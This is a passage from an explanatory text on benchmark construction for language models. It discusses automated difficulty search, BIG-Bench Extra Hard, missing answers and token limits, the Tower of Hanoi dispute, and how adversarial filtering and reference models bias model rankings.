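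One of BeTaL's programs generates problems about where particles on a square board end up after they are moved and rotated. Its settings include the width of the board, from 5 to 100 squares, and the number of moves and rotations of each kind, from 0 to 15. In each round, a "designer" model proposes settings, the program generates problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini tries to solve them. The designer is then given o4-mini's accuracy and proposes new settings. After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the settings that came closest to the target.

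The designer can only choose among the settings the program offers, so the program's author controls which demands the loop can add. A bigger board or a longer list of moves could make the problems more tedious without requiring more spatial reasoning. Settings can also fail to make a problem hard at all. In the arithmetic task, a solver has to find operations that turn one number into another, and "subtract" always means subtracting a number from itself. A long sequence that includes this step and never divides ends at 0, which the solver can reach with one subtraction.

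Dsouza and colleagues tried accuracy targets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% on three tasks, including one in which the model books flights for a simulated customer. They measured how far o4-mini's accuracy was from the target, first on the problems used in the search and then on new problems with the same settings. The table gives the average gap for each set of problems, in percentage points.

| Designer | Arithmetic: search, new | Spatial: search, new | Flights: search, new |
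|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.8, 9.0 | 0.4, 5.3 | 5.3, 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12.5, 11.8 | 3.8, 7.4 | 5.0, 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 4.2, 8.3 | 1.4, 5.0 | 3.9, 10.3 |

The gap was larger on new problems in eight of the nine cases. This is the effect described in Illustration 2, seen in a real experiment. BeTaL keeps the best of ten rounds, and a round can come close to the target partly by luck. Each round of the arithmetic task also used only ten problems, so at a true accuracy of 50% the measured accuracy would typically be off by about 16 points. The spatial task used 250 problems per round, but with GPT-5 as designer the gap still grew from 0.4 to 5.3 points.

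The gaps on new problems are the best measure of BeTaL, and they are reasonably small. By comparison, a random search that reuses its best settings had gaps of 13.1, 8.4 and 21.3 points on the three tasks. But with only three repetitions, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval around GPT-5's 5.3-point gap on the spatial task extends nearly 13 points either way.

Settings that made tasks harder for o4-mini generally also made them harder for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although those two models' accuracy was further from the targets on the arithmetic and spatial tasks. The main limitation is that someone has to write the program first. A program can easily generate moves on a board, but it is much harder to generate a medical study with a conclusion that the evidence supports.

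### Searching for hard topics

AutoBencher, by Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), changes the topic instead of the wording. It searches within a broad subject, such as history, for a narrower topic on which models do badly. GPT-4 proposes five topics per round, and the system drops any whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views. For each remaining topic, GPT-4 writes 50 questions and answers from Wikipedia articles, and a model answers the questions without seeing the articles. GPT-4 then proposes new topics, using a list of the topics so far and the model's accuracy on each. For mathematics, GPT-4 writes Python code that calculates each answer.

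After eight rounds, AutoBencher tests a larger group of models on every topic and picks the one with the highest value of

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean, a measure ArenaBencher later adopted. Novelty is high when the models' ranking differs from what their scores on older benchmarks would predict. GPT-4 then writes a larger set of questions on the chosen topic. A whole run costs about $15.

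The questions were clearly harder when GPT-4 saw earlier accuracies before proposing new topics. The best model got about 10% of the history questions in MMLU wrong, and *AutoBencher* reports an error rate of 44% on the history questions that its search found. The rate was 26% when GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing earlier accuracies. In economics, the error rates were 6% on MMLU, 32% with the full search and 21% without the earlier accuracies.

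These questions are harder, but they don't necessarily test the same skill as the ones they replace. In economics, the search found Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Google's Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on the older economics questions and sixteenth on Fordism, while a small model, OpenChat-3.5, rose from eighth to second. This result helps identify gaps in Gemini Pro's knowledge, but it is weak evidence of whether Gemini Pro understands economics, because the search looks for topics that produce surprising rankings. The filter for Wikipedia views only ensures that a topic is popular. Human raters judged the questions to be about as important as MMLU's, but a set of important questions can still leave out most of a subject.

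Giving GPT-4 the articles kept most of the answers correct, but human checkers still found errors in 5% of the questions overall, 6.7% of those in history and 7.2% of those in science. One sample question in *AutoBencher* asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct shelled sea animals, during the Permian–Triassic extinction. The answer key describes a loss of species 10 million years before the main event, so a model that correctly described what happened during the extinction itself would be marked wrong. If the best model got every faulty history question wrong, those questions would account for about 15% of its errors.

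## Adding steps, length and distracting material

Benchmark makers can also keep a task's subject and add steps, text or irrelevant detail to the questions. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) did all three in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a set of 23 reasoning tasks from Google. Each task replaces one in an older collection, BIG-Bench Hard, on which the best models were scoring above 90%.

Eight of the 23 old tasks had only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. The questions averaged only 700 characters, and some contained giveaways. In a task about which shape a list of drawing commands produces, the answer was "triangle" whenever the list had three line commands.

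Kazemi and colleagues tested each new task on two reference models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. If either model scored 70% or more, they added another kind of difficulty or replaced the task, then tested again. They set no minimum score, so scores on a task could fall far below 70%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wasn't a reference model, averaged 85.2% on the old tasks and 23.9% on the new ones. The table shows its scores on five of them.

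| Old task | New task | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a logical expression is true | Find the one true expression among five, with facts in place of some truth values | 97.6% | 27.0% |
| Decide whether an argument is valid | Work out someone's position from a list of clues | 87.6% | 44.5% |
| Choose the sentence with its adjectives in the usual English order | Infer a different order from examples, then apply it | 94.8% | 4.5% |
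| Recognise sarcasm | Label three Reddit replies as sarcastic or not, with credit only if all three are right | 86.0% | 37.5% |
| Track who holds what through a series of swaps | The same, with many more swaps | 100.0% | 9.0% |

Part of the fall comes from stricter scoring. A model that judges 86% of Reddit replies correctly, with independent mistakes, will get all three replies in a group right only 64% of the time. Grouping replies in threes could therefore account for 22 of the 48.5 points that Gemini 2.0 Flash lost on sarcasm. In another task, the model must find the longest meeting that fits several people's calendars and count the possible times for it. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 68.5%, but would have scored 78% if it had only had to find the longest meeting.

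### Replacing truth values with facts

In the old logic task, a model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not True) or False". The makers first tried much longer expressions, but a reference model did well however many clauses they added. They read its answers and found that it was writing a line of Python to evaluate the whole expression, so extra clauses made the line longer but no harder to write.

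To prevent this, they replaced some of the truth values with sentences, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" (true) or "24 − 2 is greater than 48 / 2" (false). A model can still use Python, but it first has to work out whether each sentence is true. The task now requires some knowledge of geography, which would be construct-irrelevant in a pure test of logic.

Kazemi and colleagues expected many models to find the sentences easy on their own, but occasional errors would still compound over a long expression, as they do when one question contains ten additions. The makers could measure this by asking the model about each fact separately, then scoring it only on expressions whose facts it knows. If its score stayed low, the remaining difficulty would come from combining the facts.

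The difficulty of the revised questions also depends heavily on the reference model. Kazemi and colleagues point out that if their reference model hadn't used Python, they might have stopped at the longer expressions, which would have been too easy for any model that did use it.

### Replacements that change the skill

Some of the new tasks test quite different skills from the ones they replaced. In the old task on formal fallacies, the solver had to judge whether an argument was valid. Its replacement uses zebra puzzles, in which the solver places people and their belongings in a grid using clues such as who lives next to whom. Both tasks need deduction, but zebra puzzles don't require the solver to reject a bad argument. A model that often accepts invalid arguments could still solve the puzzles, so a score on them can't replace a score on fallacies.

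The adjective task changed even more. The old version tested knowledge of English word order, which puts "big" before "red". The new version gives examples of an invented order and asks which of ten phrases follow it. In one question, o3-mini correctly inferred two parts of the invented order. The examples did not determine how these parts fitted together, so the model used English order and chose five wrong options along with the right one. This is a reasoning mistake, but knowing English well made it more likely.

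Such replacements are easier to defend for the collection as a whole, because its makers set out to test general reasoning. The skills they wanted to add included learning new rules, handling long texts and ignoring irrelevant information. But a drop from 94.8% to 4.5% doesn't show that they found harder questions about English adjectives.

The zebra puzzles also include irrelevant clues, except in the largest size. o3-mini solved 55% of the 7 × 7 puzzles, which have irrelevant clues, and 74% of the 8 × 8 puzzles, which don't. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that such clues confuse the best models. However, the two groups also differ in size, and GPT-4o did better on the smaller puzzles, solving 38% of them and 20% of the larger ones. The groups are also small, at 74 and 50 puzzles judging by the percentages. Testing the same puzzles with and without the irrelevant clues would show their effect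 more clearly.

### Longer questions and missing answers

On average, the new questions are about six times as long as the old ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to them are about seven times as long. Kazemi and colleagues use answer length as a rough measure of how much thinking a task requires, but the swapping task shows that long answers don't always involve much reasoning. One example asks who ends up with whom after seven people at a dance repeatedly trade partners. Kazemi and colleagues lengthened such questions by adding pairs of swaps that cancel out, as when two people trade partners and immediately trade back. A clever solver can cross these out and follow the few swaps that remain. Models mostly updated the full list of partners after every swap, writing a lot of text but doing little reasoning.

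Gemini 2.0 Flash ran out of output tokens on 25% of these questions, but that doesn't explain its score of 9%. If it answered all the rest, it got only 12% of them right, and guessing would give 14%. Another mistake Kazemi and colleagues found in the models' working was to follow only the swaps that involved the person in the question. This fails because the other swaps change which partner the person later receives.

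On other tasks, missing answers probably matter more. The scoring program searches for a phrase such as "The answer is:" and marks the question wrong if the phrase is missing. Several models scored below chance, and Kazemi and colleagues found that this mostly happened when a model's output broke down before it reached an answer. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored 1.5% on the task about drawing shapes, where guessing would give 6.2%. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 41.5%, but it was probably not that much better at geometry.

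In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Seddik and Fard (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran five open models on all 23 tasks, generating eight outputs per question, each limited to 8,192 tokens. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the last divides the correct answers by the share of outputs that contained an answer.

| Model | Correct | No answer found | Correct among answers found |
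|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.2% | 34.9% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 42.9% | 14% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 20.2% | 49.6% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.1% | 58.3% | 46% |

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B have nearly the same score for different reasons. Llama almost always gives an answer, but it is usually wrong. GPT-OSS answers less than half the time, but almost half of its answers are right. If every missing answer had been correct, Llama would have scored 24.6% and GPT-OSS 77.4%. The benchmark therefore gives a fairly precise estimate of Llama's reasoning ability, but leaves GPT-OSS's very uncertain.

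The last column probably makes the models look better than they are, because they are more likely to finish easy questions. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that the questions its specially trained models failed to finish in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were also harder for the original model. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found a similar pattern in small models on the MATH problems. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 18.1% of outputs had no readable answer on the hardest level, compared with at most 8.1% on the four easier levels.

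The figures for the five models don't separate answers that hit the token limit from those that ended in the wrong format. Length seems to matter, since the median output was about 19,000 characters for GPT-OSS and 2,100 for Llama-3.3-70B. But Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same median as Llama-3.3-70B and ten times as many missing answers. Its failures may come from a minority of very long outputs, which the median doesn't reflect.

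Missing answers can also distort comparisons between studies. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on computer-generated puzzles. They found that an earlier paper had underestimated the untrained model's score on BIG-Bench Hard because of problems extracting its answers. Such an error makes later training look more effective than it was. With the error corrected, their training raised the model's score from 65.9% to 75.2% on the old tasks and from 11.2% to 14.3% on the new ones.

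### How one weak task can dominate the score

When the new benchmark came out, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 9.8%, and the best reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 44.8%. These figures are harmonic means, which give much more weight to low scores than an ordinary average does. If a₁ to a₂₃ are a model's percentages on the 23 tasks, its overall score is

23 ÷ [1/(a₁ + 1) + 1/(a₂ + 1) + … + 1/(a₂₃ + 1)]

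The makers add 1 to each percentage so that the formula still works when a model scores zero. A task scored at 49% adds 1/50, or 0.02, to the sum in brackets. A task scored at zero adds 1, so it lowers the overall score as much as 50 tasks at 49%.

DeepSeek-R1 got no questions right on two tasks, one about calendars and one about a changing collection of objects. Its overall score was 23 ÷ 3.37, or 6.8%, and those two tasks contributed 2 of the 3.37 in the sum. If it had scored 10% on both, its overall score would have been 14.9%, although its ordinary average would have risen by less than one point. Its accuracy over all the questions was 34.9%, compared with 23.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

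Kazemi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to reward models that reason well on every task. The aim is reasonable, but the harmonic mean makes the overall score very sensitive to missing answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored below chance on four tasks. If it had scored at chance on those, its overall score would have risen from 6.8% to 9.7%, level with Gemini 2.0 Flash. For this reason, Kazemi and colleagues replaced below-chance scores with chance when they compared a larger Gemini model with a smaller one, but their main results don't include that correction.

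Many of the lowest scores also came from tasks that a reasoning model of the same period could do. GPT-4o scored 6.5% on counting objects in a long list and zero on the calendar questions, while o3-mini scored 90.0% and 68.5%. Those questions were hard mainly for models that didn't work through long problems reliably. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on sarcasm (24.0% against 38.5%) and on choosing the funniest cartoon caption (16.0% against 23.0%). All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how hard the tasks are for current models.

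### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers disputed whether lengthening a puzzle tests reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, adding pieces while keeping each puzzle's rules fixed. Each model had 25 attempts at each size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. The team concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

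One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of n disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. A solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of disks:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the other n − 1 disks on top of it.

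The number of moves for n disks is M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the list of moves without requiring a new idea. The table assumes ten tokens per move, and its last column gives the chance that a model writes a perfect list if each move independently has a 99.9% chance of being right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
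|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 150 | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The estimate of ten tokens per move comes from this comment. At that rate, the list of moves for 12 disks is the longest that fits within the 64,000-token limit that Shojaee and colleagues used for most of the models. Lawsen also cites an output in which a model stopped partway, "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

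The token limit can't explain the whole collapse, however. Most models failed before they reached nine disks, when the list still took up less than a tenth of the limit. Lawsen accepts this. An earlier version of the comment had put the limit at six or seven disks, assuming that models wrote out the whole list again at every step, but readers pointed out that they didn't. The revised comment argues that models stop before they reach the limit. This fits an earlier finding by Shojaee and colleagues that models wrote less reasoning as they approached the size at which they failed, though they had plenty of tokens left.

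There is also evidence of real mistakes. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) summarises the original results beyond about eight disks as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences of moves. Even rare errors can cause a collapse. Nine disks take 511 moves to solve, so a model that gets 99.1% of moves right will produce a perfect list only about 1% of the time. Lawsen objects that calculations like this assume a model can't notice and correct its own errors. That is a fair criticism of the exact figures, but a model that corrects only some of its errors will still do worse on longer lists.

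The programs Lawsen asked for are evidence that the models could produce the method, but not strong evidence that they worked it out themselves, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise with many published solutions. Lawsen also admits running too few trials for reliable statistics. In any case, knowing a method and carrying it out hundreds of times without a mistake are different skills. The original experiment tested both at once, so its results support a claim about exact execution better than a claim about planning.

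Two of the other puzzles had simpler faults. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. The largest boat in the experiment held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs, but the scoring program still gave models zero for failing to solve it. In Blocks World, the instructions asked for the shortest way to rearrange some stacks of blocks, but the program accepted any valid way. Finding the shortest way is much harder, and Lawsen points out that a model that followed the instructions would do extra work for no credit. Neither fault affects the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

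### Separating length from reasoning

The easiest check is to raise the output limit and test again. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam, began with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Most models finished well within it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in three of six trial runs because its hidden reasoning counted towards the limit. The author raised the limit to 32,000 and reran any answer that hadn't ended naturally. Even a limit that is the same for all models penalises those that write more.

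In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding, Qwen3.8-27B reached the 128,000-token limit in 150 of 500 runs, while two OpenAI models never did. Raising the limit increased Qwen's score from 66.8% to 70.0%. The gain was small partly because many of the interrupted runs already contained a complete solution. Benchmark makers should therefore record both whether a run hit the limit and whether its output contains an answer.

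Raising the token limit doesn't always help. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), a higher limit improved GPT 5.4's score, but the model still ran out of tokens on some questions, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer. Some open models found the right place in a long list, then kept repeating the same line. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* found that its trained models stopped gaining correct answers well before the limit. Failures like these show a real weakness in the model, but not necessarily in the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

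A higher token limit can also leave the relative difficulty of questions almost unchanged. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) raised the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, which cut the share of missing answers from 9.8% to 3.3%. It then compared which questions would be selected by difficulty under each limit. Of the questions selected under at least one limit, 90% were selected under both. For two runs at the same limit, the figure was 88%, so changing the limit made no more difference than repeating the test.

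Makers should also report missing answers separately from wrong ones, because missing answers can lower a score by at most their share of all answers. *GTA* (2026) did this for problems about networks of connected points. The token limit cut off 0.5% of answers to the easy questions and 2.1% of answers to the hard ones. These were too few to explain the gaps of 7.0 points on the easy questions and 3.8 on the hard ones between two versions of its system. This conclusion isn't possible when 58% of answers are missing, as they were for GPT-OSS-20B.

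Letting models run code shows how much of the difficulty is bookkeeping. A few lines of Python can track any number of swaps between dancers, so a model that fails by hand but succeeds with Python has understood the problem but lost track of the details. That failure should count if the specification says the benchmark measures careful work without tools, and the makers can report scores with and without code.

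The most direct way to check whether length or reasoning makes a question harder is to change one while keeping the other the same. For the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, a question writer could ask which disk moves on the 200th of the 255 moves, instead of asking for the whole list. The answer (the fourth smallest) stays short however many disks there are, though a solver may find it from a pattern without planning every move.

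BIG-Bench Extra Hard makes its task about drawing shapes harder in two ways. It breaks some lines into several shorter pieces, which adds commands without changing the picture, and it makes some shapes appear only where lines cross, so a solver has to work out the crossings. The questions combine few or many breaks with crossings or no crossings. o3-mini scored 58% with few breaks and 47% with many, a gap that could be chance with about 100 questions in each group. It scored 72% without crossings and 33% with them, so most of the added difficulty for this model came from the crossings.

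## Choosing the models that steer the revision

With BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reference model's use of Python affected when the revision stopped. The effect of choosing one reference model over another is easiest to study in adversarial filtering, where no questions are rewritten. Benchmark makers start with a large pool of questions and remove those that a chosen model answers correctly, so any difference between two sets filtered from the same pool comes from the filter.

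### How AFLite filters questions

The best-studied filter is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of puzzles about pronouns, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it on other datasets, including SNLI, a test of natural language inference. Each SNLI question has a description and a statement, and the model has to decide whether the description implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither.

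A model that reads only the statement should have to guess, which would give about 33%. But RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 72% this way. The people who wrote the statements had left clues in their wording, for example by using "not" more often in contradictions. AFLite is meant to remove questions with such giveaways, including ones that no researcher has noticed. It works as follows:

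1. Train the reference model on a small part of the data, then set that part aside.
2. Use the model to turn each remaining question into a representation, a long list of numbers that encodes the text.
3. Split the questions at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on one part to predict the answer key from the numbers, and test it on the other part.
4. Repeat step 3 with many random splits. A question's predictability score is the share of its test predictions that were right.
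5. Remove the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they score above a threshold.
6. Go back to step 3 with the questions that are left. Stop when too few of them exceed the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

If 50 classifiers predict the answer to a question and 40 are right, the question's score is 0.8, and a threshold of 0.75 would remove it. The classifiers are deliberately weak and usually just compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the reference model's representation of the question. They succeed when the answer is easy to extract from that representation. This can happen because the question contains a giveaway or because the representation captures the question's meaning, and AFLite cannot distinguish the two.

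Filtering SNLI with RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains only about four of the 30 points. Accuracy without the description fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, which suggests that the filtering removed many giveaways. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove questions that are genuinely easy.

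The paper's main evidence for filtering is that RoBERTa did better on some separate tests after training on filtered questions. On one set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. This is a good reason to filter training data, but it doesn't show that the filtered questions make a better test.

### Comparing eighteen filters

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined that separately. They changed AFLite so that the classifiers learned only from training questions. In each round, the same classifiers scored the evaluation questions, and the algorithm removed those scoring above the threshold. The models under test still trained on the full training data, so only the test changed.

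One study filtered four datasets separately with each of 18 models, then tested all 18 on every filtered set. SNLI and the more varied MNLI test natural language inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning.

Stronger filters generally produced harder tests for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed well above chance.

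The models' rankings also changed from one filter to the next, especially on MNLI and SNLI. This could mean that the filtered sets are unreliable for comparing models, but Phang and colleagues also offer a less worrying explanation. With the strongest filters, all the scores on these two datasets lay between about 35% and 45%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With eighteen models spread over ten points, the average gap between neighbours in the ranking is only 0.6 points. If 1,000 questions remained, the margin of error on each score would be about three points, so many models would change places by chance.

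*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) supports this explanation with a study of MMLU-Pro, whose makers removed MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, then reviewed the rest. Li compared how 75 models ranked on the remaining MMLU questions and on the full set. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size. But among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the remaining questions, where guessing gives 25%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, compared with 1 to 8 for random subsets. This suggests that most of the changes in order were among models that were practically guessing, although the evidence is weaker than a planned test because Li chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results.

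However, chance doesn't explain all of Phang and colleagues' results. When they filtered a dataset with a model and then tested a fully trained version of the same model, its rank fell by several places in almost every case and never rose. Chance alone would have moved some models up. Filtering therefore made the test harder for every model, and especially for the one used as the filter.

People also disagreed more on the questions that stronger filters kept. Five people had labelled each MNLI question, and their average agreement was 88.5% on the full set but 73.2% on the questions that survived the strongest filter. Agreement on the questions removed in the first round was about 91%, whichever model did the filtering. A question that divides people may be difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and Phang and colleagues could not say how common each case was. They suggest asking models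 to predict the spread of people's answers, since accuracy counts only the majority's answer as right.

### Writing questions to fool a model

Benchmark makers can ask people to write new questions that a reference model gets wrong, instead of filtering existing ones. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) did this for natural language inference over three rounds. A paid writer received a short passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote a statement for which that answer would be correct. The writer saw the model's answer immediately and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

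If the model was wrong, two other people checked the statement, and a third settled any disagreement. The test sets contain only statements that the model got wrong and that passed this check. The team then trained a new model on the collected data and used it as the reference model for the next round.

BERT was the reference model in round 1. Rounds 2 and 3 used several copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random training seeds, and the program picked one copy for each attempt. The last three rows of the table give the accuracy of models trained on data from all three rounds and on older data.

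| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Statements that fooled it and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Each round was harder than the one before for all three models. But RoBERTa's lead over BERT was 16.4 points in round 1, where writers had tried to write questions that BERT would get wrong, and less than one point in rounds 2 and 3, where they had targeted RoBERTa instead. On MNLI, which was built without either model, RoBERTa led by about five points. XLNet, which was never a reference model, trailed RoBERTa slightly on MNLI but came first in rounds 2 and 3. With about 1,000 questions per round, chance could explain XLNet's 1.8-point lead in round 2, but not the loss of nearly all of RoBERTa's 16-point lead over BERT.

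*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) provides evidence on whether the reference model also changed what the questions tested. An expert labeled the reasoning behind all 3,200 questions in the development sets, which are separate from the test sets. A question could have several labels.

| Reasoning needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
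| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inferences, such as negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a phrase refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Wordplay, word order and implied meaning | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

Williams and colleagues suggest that the questions in each round reflect the weaknesses of that round's reference model. Question writers found that using numbers fooled the first model. The next models improved after training on those questions, and numbers then fooled them less often.

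The sources of the passages explain the large drop in round 3 better, though. Rounds 1 and 2 used only Wikipedia passages, which often open with dates, while round 3 added news, fiction, instructions and other texts. Across all rounds, 39.7% of the Wikipedia questions involved numbers. Rounds 1 and 2 supplied 793 of these, so about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia questions in round 3, or 40%, must have involved numbers too. The same calculation gives about 42% for basic inferences, close to the figure for round 2. The mix of reasoning on Wikipedia passages therefore hardly changed in round 3. The rise in basic inferences between rounds 1 and 2 is better evidence that the reference model had an effect, because both rounds used the same kind of passage.

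### The dispute over adversarial questions

Bowman and Dahl, who warned that filtering can remove a whole ability from a test, also argue that questions current models fail are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a benchmark made up of its own mistakes, so we can learn little about the model or the questions from a low score alone. Filtering also tends to make a dataset less varied, because it concentrates on whatever is hard for the reference model, and this makes validity harder to achieve.

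They also point out that a developer could top such a benchmark with a model that differs from the reference model but is no better. The benchmark includes the questions that the reference model gets wrong and omits most of those it gets right, so a new model that makes just as many mistakes, but on different questions, will look much stronger. A developer could even aim for this by avoiding the reference model's training data. XLNet's results in rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI show how a ranking could change this way, though nobody designed XLNet to exploit this effect.

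In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe a platform for continuously collecting adversarial questions. They argue that a system's worst performance matters more than its average performance if people are going to rely on it in critical settings. Models that beat people on standard benchmarks still failed simple examples written to catch them. Nie and colleagues say their procedure can continue indefinitely, because if models master one round, people can write another against the new models.

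Hard questions also have a statistical advantage, which Bowman and Dahl accept. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy takes a few thousand questions. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same proportion of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many.

The two sides partly agree. Kiela and colleagues accept that adversarial questions alone can give an unnatural dataset, so they recommend adding ordinary questions and testing models on the questions from every earlier round. They also admit that they can't guarantee anything about future models. Bowman and Dahl see a use for contests that measure how hard it is to fool each of several systems. Every system in such a contest faces questions written against it, so none gains by being unlike a single reference model.

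Researchers still disagree about whether adversarial questions can be the main measure of progress. The experiments with AFLite and Adversarial NLI support Bowman and Dahl, who argue that they can't. A collection of questions that RoBERTa gets wrong can help someone repair RoBERTa, but it distorts a comparison between RoBERTa and XLNet.

### Using several reference models

One possible remedy is to filter questions with several models together. Phang and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. They noted that it wouldn't help with questions on which people disagree, since every strong filter kept those.

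Li has since measured how much being one of the deciding models lowers a model's score. Suppose eight models vote, and the makers remove a question if at least five get it right. One model's vote makes no difference on most questions, but it decides the outcome if exactly four of the other seven are right. The makers then keep the question only if the eighth model gets it wrong. A model's vote can therefore only lower its own score on the final benchmark, as long as the makers score the same answers that it voted with.

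Li simulated many such panels using stored results from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and from MMLU. A model's penalty is how much lower it scores when it votes than when an outside model votes in its place.

| Benchmark | Models voting | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 points |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 points |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 points |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 points |

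A penalty of four points could easily reverse the order of two leading models, and few benchmark makers could use 96 models to avoid it. Testing the voters again reduces the penalty with fewer models. When eight models voted with their answers to one version of the BigCodeBench prompts and Li scored their answers to another version, the penalty fell from 4.05 points to 1.24. About a third of the original penalty therefore seems to come from lasting weaknesses of the voters, and the rest from the particular answers they gave when voting.

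Another problem is that related models share weaknesses. Choosing models from different developers addresses this. For each of seven model families, Li compared two eight-model panels, one with four members from that family and one with a single member. Family members that had never voted did 0.66 points worse with the concentrated panel, relative to similar models from other families. The effect is small, and Li did not test whether the more varied panels produced better rankings. But both panels had eight members and required a majority, so the experiment provides little evidence about benchmarks that rely on one or two models from a single developer.

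Four of the eight models used to filter MMLU-Pro's questions belonged to Meta's Llama 2 family. On the questions that survived, Llama-2-13b scored 5.4 points lower than expected from models of similar overall accuracy, while Yi-6B, another filter model, scored 1.1 points higher. When Li included models that other developers had built from the eight filter models, 36 pairs of models clearly changed order, and in every pair the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2. The later review also affected which questions survived, so the filter may not explain all of these differences.

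Requiring at least two models to fail a question before keeping it, instead of one, screens out most chance mistakes. If four unrelated models each answer a sound question correctly 95% of the time, this rule cuts the chance of keeping that question from 19% to 1.4%. It doesn't screen out questions with wrong answer keys, because all four models would fail those.

### Testing on held-out models

Benchmark makers should also report scores for held-out models, which played no part in making the questions harder. The reference model's score falls partly because that model was used to select the questions, which cannot explain a fall in a held-out model's score.

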